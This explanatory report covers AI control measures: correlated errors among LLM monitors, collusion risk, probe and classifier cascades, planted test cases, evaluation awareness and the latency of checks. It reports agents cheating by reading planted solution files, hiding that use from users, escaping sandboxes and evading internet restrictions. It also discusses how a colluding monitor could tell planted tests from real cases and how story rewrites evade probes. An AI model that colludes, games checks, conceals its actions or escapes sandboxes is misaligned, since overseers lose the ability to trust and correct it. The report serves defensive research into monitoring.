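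The nine judges were also wrong on 9.1% of the 319 pairs on which they all agreed, whereas unanimous independent judges would have been wrong on roughly 0.02%. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of independent judges was only 2.67.

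A developer can also let any one monitor block an action instead of requiring a majority vote. Suppose two monitors each have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss 4% of harmful actions, so the pair's recall is 96%, and its false-positive rate is 9.75%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the pair's recall is about 90% and its false-positive rate is about 7.9%. Shared errors therefore reduce the extra false alarms as well as the extra catches. The pair should be compared with a single monitor whose threshold is lowered until its false-positive rate is also 7.9%.

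### Does a different model family help?

Using a different model seems to help. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. By the formula, a pair of copies counts as 1.05 independent monitors and a pair of different models as 1.26. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models.

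Studies disagree on whether the second model should come from a different family. Hossain and colleagues had six leading models judge 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. Three of the judges were Gemini models, and together they were equivalent to 1.64 independent judges. The other three, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, came from different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found a clearer benefit from using models from different families.

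| Average error correlation | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges of sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading judges of answers | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *Hidden Clones*, 17 models on images | 0.67 | 0.53 |

In Kohli's study, the three most similar pairs of judges were all made up of models from different companies. The closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each model family lowered the panel's effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard cases.

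Models may become more alike as they get stronger. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%, and 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select the right answer. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

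Some results are more favourable to mixed panels. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check product facts, such as whether a description supported a stated colour. The 21 judges had an average correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, yet their majority vote beat each individual judge. Three model families with one prompt each scored 91.8%, against 89.9% for one family with three prompts. All 21 judgements together cost about 2.3 cents per product.

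The panel's lead over the best single judge may be partly due to how the reference labels were checked. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 89% of the labels without human review because the panel agreed with them, and an audit suggested that about 2.4% of those labels were wrong. A judge that correctly disagreed with the panel in those cases would be marked wrong. The panel scored 95% and the best family about 93%, so these label errors could explain most of the difference.

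Evidence from coding agents is scarcer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 could judge whether agents had met written requirements. On coding tasks, the judges' errors overlapped by only 20.6% on average. GPT-5.4 was notably strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory. Overlap percentages don't convert directly into correlations, because they depend on how often each judge errs. If overlap means the number of mistakes both judges made divided by the number that at least one made, two independent judges that were each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by 11%. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a second strong model could notice what the first one missed.

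*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also found that, on all seven benchmarks, a consensus of other models chose between DeepSeek-V3.2's candidate answers better than DeepSeek-V3.2 did. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an earlier software study in which combining models made failures less correlated, but the gain in reliability was less than half of what it would have been if failures were independent. The gain depended far more on which models the researchers combined than on the prompts.

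Using models that differ in how readily they commit to a verdict may matter more than using models from different developers. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from a different family than the judge shared no fewer errors with it. The useful combinations paired an indecisive model with a decisive one. The best of them reached 186 correct verdicts, but a smaller judge alone reached the same number in 46 seconds. Only two different judges were involved, so these results are a reason for caution rather than a general rule.

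Mixing strong and weak models produced the most independent errors in Hossain and colleagues' experiments. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.88 to 3.83. The mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok on RewardBench (91.5% against 93.3%) but more accurate on a second dataset, about safety (71.3% against 68.0%).

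Part of that low correlation comes from the gap in error rates. On RewardBench the small models were wrong about 34% of the time and the leading ones about 11%. Even if a small model repeated every mistake a leading one made, its other mistakes would keep the correlation below about 0.5. A correlation of 0.07 implies that the small model is right in more than half of the cases the leading model gets wrong. But it also gets a third of all cases wrong, so the developer has to work out which of its objections to believe.

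Different brand names therefore don't reliably show that monitors are independent, and developers should measure independence on their own cases. Kohli's estimate stabilized after about 200 items. A monitoring team would need roughly 200 harmful cases and 200 harmless ones, because monitors that miss the same attacks may not raise the same false alarms.

### Why uncorrelated errors do not rule out collusion

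All of these correlations show how often judges fail together when, as far as anyone knows, they are trying to give the right answer. Collusion depends on whether two monitors would both choose to pass the same harmful work. They could do that even if their errors looked unrelated in every test, and two models might share many honest errors while only one of them was willing to collude.

A monitor from another developer can therefore help against collusion even if it does little to reduce ordinary errors. Suppose a monitor running the same model as the agent catches 80% of harmful actions, a monitor from another developer catches 70%, and either can block an action. If the same-model monitor colludes and passes everything, the pair still catches 70%, however correlated their errors were in testing. If the second monitor were also a copy of the agent, the pair might catch nothing. Majority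 voting would remove this protection on a panel of two copies of the agent and one outside monitor, because the copies could collude and always outvote the outside monitor.

Nobody has measured how likely a second model is to collude when the first one does. Aharon and colleagues' coordination games suggest that tacit coordination is harder between models from different families. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models, so the chance that the second model also colludes may not be negligible.

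Monitors can fail together even when their effective number is high. Hossain and colleagues kept the votes of ten judges fixed and reversed the reference answers on up to 20% of 2,000 pairs. They chose pairs where judges with a strong position bias (a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears) had backed the answer that now counted as wrong. The majority was then wrong on almost every reversed pair. Yet the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, because the biased judges were now wrong where the others were right. A colluding group within a panel could produce the same pattern.

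If every monitor approves the same harmful action, there is no disagreement to notice. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about judges that all respond to the same false cue. It also cites a proof that the correlations between pairs of judges are not enough to calculate how often the whole panel is wrong at once.

An extra monitor that can block actions but cannot overrule another monitor's block never lowers recall at the existing thresholds, whereas paraphrasing and redaction can. The developer therefore doesn't need to believe that collusion is likely to justify adding one, as long as its benefits outweigh its false alarms and the compute it uses.

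### Linear probes, the cheapest extra monitors

Running a second large model on every action may double the cost of monitoring. Developers of content filters, which screen users' requests and the model's answers, have done the most to reduce such costs, and linear probes are one of their main tools.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability of harm:

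$$p = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

Here *z* is the list of activations, *w* the weights and *b* the constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, the developer runs labelled text through the model and adjusts *w* and *b* until harmful text gets high values of *p* and harmless text gets low ones.

The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many. The probes in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr et al., 2025) add terms to the formula that multiply activations together, and compute them only when the simple sum gives an ambiguous answer.

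Cunningham and colleagues made two changes that greatly improved their probe. During training, they averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. They also gave more weight to the passages the probe scored as most suspicious. Because labels apply to whole conversations, the probe would otherwise learn to treat the innocent opening of a harmful conversation as harmful.

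Probes also seem to make different mistakes from other monitors. On about 7,000 attempts to obtain harmful information, a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers, and cost less. Changing the monitoring method may therefore increase independence more than changing the model family.

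A linear probe is too simple to recognise a plan and decide to go along with it, so it cannot collude in the way a language model might. But it relies on the activations of the model under suspicion, and a company that rents its working agent from another developer normally lacks access to them.

### How a cascade saves computing power

A cascade starts with a cheap monitor that scores every action. Actions with low scores go ahead. The rest go to an expensive monitor, which decides whether to block them. If the cheap monitor costs $c_1$ per action, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and a share *f* of actions reaches the expensive one, the average cost is

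$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

An alert from the cheap monitor only triggers a check by the expensive one, so the developer can set a low alert threshold and tolerate many false alarms. But the expensive monitor doesn't check actions that the cheap one lets through. If the cheap monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and the expensive one catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Claude Code's two-stage monitor works this way, and a detector as cheap as Belenky and colleagues' could serve as a first stage.

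The best-documented savings come from Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation checked questions and answers separately. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), these filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

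Some harmful answers look harmless without the question, so Anthropic replaced these filters with a classifier that reads the whole exchange as the model writes. Testers then found serious gaps less than half as often per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced this cost in two steps.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
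|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073% |
| Classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the cascade of two classifiers, the first cost a third as much as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The formula gives 1/3 + 0.1, or 43% of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The reported saving over the whole-exchange classifier was larger (5.4-fold) because Anthropic had also switched to a newer classifier that was three times cheaper by itself.

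In the final system described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% more computation. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

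The paper's headline 40-fold saving compares the final system with the whole-exchange classifier. Compared with the first generation, the saving is about 29-fold. The fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the 0.38% originally published for the first generation, but only about a third lower than the rebuilt first generation's 0.073%.

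The cheaper system does not seem to be any less safe than the first generation. Testers found one serious gap in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the first generation. At the first generation's rate, they would have expected to find between three and four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the new system is safer is therefore weaker than its low rate suggests.

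### What a cheap first stage can miss

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a probe at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model monitor. The paper also describes a cascade that passes a request when the probe's score is very low, blocks it when the score is very high, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than either monitor alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at around a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, and Google's measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

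In the detailed results, a basic linear probe trained only on short prompts missed 99% of attacks in very long ones, because averaging over the whole text diluted the signal. A better design, which looks for the most suspicious short stretch, missed 3%. This choice matters for monitoring agents, whose transcripts can be very long. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Even the better design missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, twice Flash's miss rate.

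In a cascade, a confident mistake by an early stage is worse than an uncertain one, because later stages don't get to check it. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built a filter whose early stages look for known patterns and telltale words and pass uncertain cases on to a neural network. On familiar kinds of traffic, the word-based stage settled 80% of cases, and the whole cascade was up to five times cheaper than running the neural network on everything. On unfamiliar attacks, the word-based stage confidently let 72% through, so the neural network never saw them.

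Anthropic, Google, and Majhi and colleagues all designed these systems to stop users from misusing a model. A user with a harmful request is outside the system and cannot count on the monitor to share their aim. The results therefore show what monitoring costs, but not whether any of these systems would resist collusion between a working agent and its monitor.

The savings could still make an independent panel affordable. Five large monitors reading everything cost five times as much as one. If a probe first narrows the traffic to 5.5%, all five cost 0.275 times as much as one monitor reading everything. But if the first stage were a copy of the working agent, it could pass harmful work without any independent monitor seeing it. A developer worried about collusion should keep such copies out of the first stage and also send the panel a random sample of the actions that the first stage passed.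 A 1% sample would raise the cost only from 0.275 to about 0.32.

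## What do planted test cases cost, and what can they show?

A random sample of the actions that a first stage passed will usually contain no harmful ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Developers can get around this by planting test cases whose right answers they already know.

To test a monitor, the developer shows it a harmful action, such as a command that deletes everyone's branches, and records whether the monitor flags it. The command doesn't have to run. To test an agent, the developer gives it an ordinary task with a harmful shortcut available, such as using a password left in a file, and records whether the agent takes it.

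If an agent takes 10% of harmful opportunities and the monitor misses 17% of harmful actions, 1.7% of opportunities should end in unflagged harm, assuming the monitor is no more likely to miss the harm this agent chooses than the harm somebody wrote for the test. Collusion would break that assumption, and so would ordinary leniency, since monitors can appear more accurate on other models' work than on their own. A safer design gives the agent the opportunity and then has the monitor judge whatever the agent did.

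Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of one route to collusion, in which a monitor is lenient towards copies of itself. Claude graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, and Anthropic told it that either another copy of Claude or a different company's model had produced them. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards supposed copies, but by only 0.1 points out of 10. This is mildly reassuring, though a label in the prompt is a weak cue, and a model willing to collude might suspect a test when told who wrote the transcript.

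### How many cases does a test need?

The calculation that Gao used for false alarms also works for misses. If a monitor catches all of *n* independent harmful cases, the upper limit on its miss rate *p*, at 95% confidence, is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a monitor catches all 60 planted cases, its miss rate is therefore below 3/60, or 5%, with 95% confidence.

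A monitor that misses some cases needs a larger test. For a margin of error *d*, the usual approximation is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Claude Code's monitor had a miss rate of 17% on 52 cases, with a range of 9% to 30%. Narrowing that range to plus or minus 5 points would take about 217 cases, and narrowing it to plus or minus 2.5 points would take about 868.

Measuring how much paraphrasing or redaction lowers the monitor's recall is harder still, because the developer has to detect a small difference between results with and without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 78%, a developer would need about 6,500 harmful cases for each condition. If the developer runs the same cases under both conditions and the monitor's verdict changes on only 4% of them, about 780 cases are enough. Even so, the loss of 0.004 that a developer could justify at a 1% chance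 of collusion is far too small for most teams to measure.

Repeating a test case usually provides less evidence than adding a new one. Anthropic hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material could take over its agents. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with Claude Code's monitor. If the 720 attempts were independent cases, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.4%. If repeats of a scenario nearly always turn out the same way, the amount of evidence is closer to that from 72 cases, and the limit is about 4%.

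### What does each case cost?

Writing the test cases is usually the largest expense. Anthropic's main behavioural test of Mythos 5.1 used about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. If each took an hour, which is only a guess, the set would have taken one person more than a year of work. Another model then played the users and simulated some of the tools, in about 4,100 sessions for each model tested. Anthropic can reuse the descriptions for later models, so the cost per test falls over time.

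Running the cases is cheap by comparison. A monitor test needs one model call, which costs about a cent at the price Belenky and colleagues gave for GPT-5.4 reading a transcript. An agent test costs more because the agent must attempt the whole task. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) spent about $2,500 on 2,225 runs of coding agents, or $1.12 a run.

A planted harmful action is already labelled as harmful, but a second person should check the label, because the user's request may turn out to permit the action. In an agent test, a person, a model or logging software has to label the agent's actions afterwards.

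Software that tracks which cases are planted can remove their alerts from the human reviewers' queue, unless the developer wants to test the reviewers as well. A person still needs to look at the planted cases that the monitor misses.

The table shows what a monitor test might cost, assuming 30 minutes to write a case, 10 minutes to check it and 15 minutes to investigate a miss.

| | 60 cases, no misses | 217 cases, 17% missed |
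|---|---|---|
| Writing | 30 hours | 109 hours |
| Checking labels | 10 hours | 36 hours |
| Investigating misses | none | 9 hours |
| Model calls | $0.60 | $2.17 |

The table leaves out the engineering needed to keep planted cases away from real systems. If the monitor approves a planted deletion, something else has to stop the command from running. The transcripts also have to stay out of future training data, or later models may learn what the tests look like. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that learning about tests in training may make models behave more safely, even when they never mention being tested.

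Agent tests need stronger isolation because the agent takes real actions. While an external partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model used a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

### One dangerous command, shown to 1,053 people

A planted test can be very easy to isolate. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed only the text of one permission request, so approving the dangerous command did no damage. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

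Anthropic reports overall block rates of 13.6% for the testers and 89% for the monitor, as well as how often the two disagreed. Together, these figures are enough to calculate how often both blocked, only the testers did, only the monitor did, or neither did.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the monitor or a routine human approval could have blocked the command, the two together would have caught 943 cases, compared with 937 for the monitor alone. Human approval, as a second check on clearly dangerous commands, would have added about half a percentage point to the share caught.

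People also got worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is an obvious explanation. Rarity may be another, since a longer session means more harmless requests for each dangerous one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. They also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests they had become less willing to report anything.

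The experiment doesn't show how many harmless commands the testers or the monitor would have blocked. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Real users do pay attention to some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The commands in the experiment were also obviously dangerous, which probably made them easier for the monitor to catch. The monitor did far worse on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues wrote.

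### Planting opportunities automatically

Roth and colleagues adapted the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line work, to avoid writing agent tests by hand. Each task came with a reference solution and a set of tests. A script copies both into a folder called "admin" in the agent's workspace, as though somebody had left them there by accident. File watchers, small programs that log every time something reads or changes a file, record whether the agent touched the copies, so nobody has to judge the transcript.

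The researchers ran five agents with instructions that varied in how much they revealed about the planted files. Three of the five conditions are below, each with 85 to 89 completed runs per agent.

| Share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
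| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the middle condition the most realistic, because a developer can forbid cheating in general but cannot list weaknesses that nobody has found. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rates behind the zeros in the last column could be as high as about 3.4%.

The watchers cover only the planted files, so an agent that cheats in some other way counts as honest, and the rates are a lower limit on all cheating. Rates for one kind of cheating are also a poor guide to rates for another. Four of these models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie, another coding benchmark. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench.

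A recorded access doesn't prove bad intent either. The note in the folder, as printed in the paper, describes the contents but doesn't tell the agent to keep out. An agent that searched every file in its workspace for a word would presumably set off the watchers too. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. It is worth recording separately whether the agent admits what it did. In a similar test by Anthropic, where the answer to a coding task was already in the agent's environment, 70.1% of the time Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user.

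The method could also supply cases for testing monitors. Across all five conditions, 359 of 2,183 completed runs triggered the watchers, at a cost of about $7 per flagged transcript. That is less than 40 minutes of a person's time would cost, and the agents produced the transcripts themselves. A person would still have to remove the innocent accesses, and check the unflagged runs for other kinds of cheating before using them as harmless examples.

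### How often do models recognise a test?

A planted case is a fair sample of real behaviour only if the model treats it like real work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than the same company's other models in the study.

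The task is similar to a monitor's, since the model reads a transcript and gives a verdict. But the tests were mostly standard benchmarks, which may be easier to spot than one altered command in a real session. Li and colleagues also treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. In one part of the study, the models mistook real coding sessions for tests about half the time.

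Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives much lower figures. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5% of their reasoning in every condition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the written answers of six open-weight models with the results of a linear probe on their activations. The probe separated test questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness. The probe may have partly picked up differences in subject matter, because the benchmark questions were unlike ordinary chats.

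Internal readings of larger models give similar evidence. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, such readings suggested that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. A developer who looks for suspicion in the chain of thought will therefore miss much of it.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. The article also covers tests on over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

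Some of that fall could come from Mythos 5.2 recognising the test. But Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% while voicing suspicion less often, so better training probably explains much of the fall.

### How recognition biases the result

The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it notices a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misaligned behaviour rose in some cases. Even then, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

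Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that thinks nothing is real may see no harm in misbehaving. In some transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's internal readings suggested that the model thought its environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Recognising a test sometimes seems to matter little. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on their answers.

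For a colluding monitor, the first kind of bias is the dangerous one. Let *a* be the share of planted cases that the monitor recognises, and suppose it flags all of those. If it misses a share *m* of the cases it takes for real, the developer will observe a miss rate of only $(1-a)m$. The miss rate on real work is then

$$m = \frac{\text{observed miss rate}}{1-a}$$

A perfect score on 60 cases puts the observed rate below 5%. If the monitor recognised 80% of the cases as tests, only the other 12 showed how it treats real work, and the limit on *m* rises to 25%. A monitor that recognised every case would get a perfect score however it treated real work.

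Airports have faced a similar problem with human screeners for years. Their X-ray machines can project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags. These planted threats make targets less rare, give screeners feedback, and help identify those who miss too many. At many airports, screeners who score below the minimum must retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

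In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 X-ray images of bags with planted threats. The images came from a European airport where staff caught 88% of planted threats. About 34% of the images looked wrong. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

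If staff had recognised and caught all of those images, their hit rate on the rest would have been (0.88 − 0.34)/0.66, or about 82%. They would have missed 18% of realistic threats instead of 12%. The true bias at this airport was probably smaller, because staff can still miss an odd-looking image.

Screeners found fault with 65% of the images that showed a threat among loose items in a tray, but with only 8% of those that showed it in a bag. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports something similar for open-weight language models, whose recognition of tests depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. A developer with limited writing time should probably make the harmful action fit the user's request before adding realistic file names and logs.

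Starting from real sessions helps with both. Anthropic does this for some scenarios, but sparingly, because a test built around a few sessions may measure only those situations, and because a transcript from one model can look unfamiliar to another.

### Can imperfect tests still deter collusion?

To let real harm through without failing tests, a monitor has to tell real harmful cases from planted ones. Suppose there are ten planted cases for every real one. Before the monitor looks for clues, a harmful action is then ten times as likely to be planted as real. Even if the monitor finds a clue that is 20 times as common in real cases, there is still a one in three chance that the case is planted. If the developer would retire a monitor that failed a few obvious cases, the monitor would take a large risk each time it let a harmful action through.

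Keeping up that ratio can take a lot of work. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, ten planted cases for each real one add only 0.1% to the monitor's workload. But a service that handles a million actions a day would need 1,000 planted cases daily, or about 670 hours of work at 40 minutes each. The developer would have to reuse cases or have a model write variations, and either could create patterns that help the monitor recognise planted cases. Deterrence also works only on a monitor that tries to avoid being caught, and it doesn't reduce unintentional errors.

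## How much delay do the measures add?

Planted test cases for a monitor can run when nobody is waiting for an answer. Paraphrasing, redaction and extra monitors often run during a task, so they can delay the agent and the person waiting for its work. How long they wait depends largely on whether the agent may continue before the monitor's verdict.

A blocking check holds an action until the monitor approves it. A parallel check runs while the agent works and interrupts the agent if the monitor objects. After-the-fact review examines a record of what the agent did.

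| | What has to wait | What can happen before a flag takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking check | The action and everything that depends on it | Nothing from that action |
| Parallel check | At most the end of the task, if the last verdict is late | Whatever the agent does while the monitor is reading |
| After-the-fact review | Nothing | Everything until somebody stops the agent |

OpenAI's software for building agents lets developers check a user's request either before the agent starts (blocking) or while it runs (parallel). According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, parallel checks are the default and minimize delay, but the agent may already have run tools by the time a check flags the request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking checks where starting the agent would be too costly or too risky.

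A parallel check is almost useless against an agent that is about to delete branches on a shared server, because the deletion might take a second and a verdict that arrives later can't prevent it. The same check would work much better against an agent copying a large database to an outside address, since interrupting the copy after half a second would protect nearly all of the data.

A parallel check can also prevent harm completely if it reads the agent's chain of thought, because thinking changes nothing outside the model and the monitor can object before the agent acts. Content filters have started to work this way. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a filter that reads each token as the model writes it and can stop a harmful answer partway through. Filters built for finished text can check partial answers too, but they have to reread the answer each time, which wastes computing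 power.

### How far can an agent get before somebody stops it?

With after-the-fact review, the number of further actions an agent can take is roughly

$$N = \frac{t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{stop}}}{t_{\text{step}}}$$

The number of steps an agent can take before a response takes effect is the time needed to raise an alert, decide what to do and carry out the decision, divided by the time the agent needs for one step. *Held While Waiting* (2026) timed 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, from a computer with a round-trip time of about 200 milliseconds to the server, and 30 calls to two public web services that stood in for an agent's tools. The median was 4.23 seconds for a model call and 0.97 seconds for a tool call, so a step with one of each takes about 5.2 seconds. Agents in real use waited less than this, so they could take more steps in the same time.

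OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern about a model in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. An agent that takes a step every 5.2 seconds could take about 690 actions in that hour.

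Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports a longer incident in September 2026, in which an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. At 5.2 seconds a step, a single agent could have taken about 1,900 actions between getting around the restrictions and being stopped. A faster monitor would have helped very little, because nearly all of the delay came after the alert.

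OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system that must authorise every request a research job makes to a model. Up to 35 seconds can pass between an order to stop a job and the end of the model's output, because Control Room stores authorisations for a short time to cope with the volume of requests (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). In that time, the agent can take about seven more actions. Control Room cuts off the model but not the agent's tools, so a command already running would presumably continue. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests, which is safe but stops every research job.

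Letting the agent continue while the monitor checks its work reduces delay, but it doesn't reduce the computing power that monitoring needs. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

### Why is a rewrite slow and a one-word verdict fast?

A language model can process the tokens of its input together, but it writes its output one token at a time, and each token has to wait for the one before. The time for a call is therefore roughly

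$$T = t_0 + nw$$

where $t_0$ is the time to read the input, *n* is the number of tokens the model writes and *w* is the time it needs for each.

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, built a small monitor that allows an action, asks the user about it or refuses it. They timed it on 277 steps with a single A40, a fairly modest graphics processor. A check took 1.57 seconds when the monitor wrote 78 tokens and 0.15 seconds when it wrote three, so *w*, the time per written token, was about 0.019 seconds. The agent itself took 3.75 seconds per step, so the 78-token check added 42% to the time for a step and the three-token check added 4%.

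A monitor that writes a single token can be faster still. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one in commercial use with a median time per call of 19 to 25 milliseconds. One call in ten took longer than about 60 milliseconds. These times exclude delays from the network and the surrounding software, and the system rejected any input longer than 4,096 tokens.

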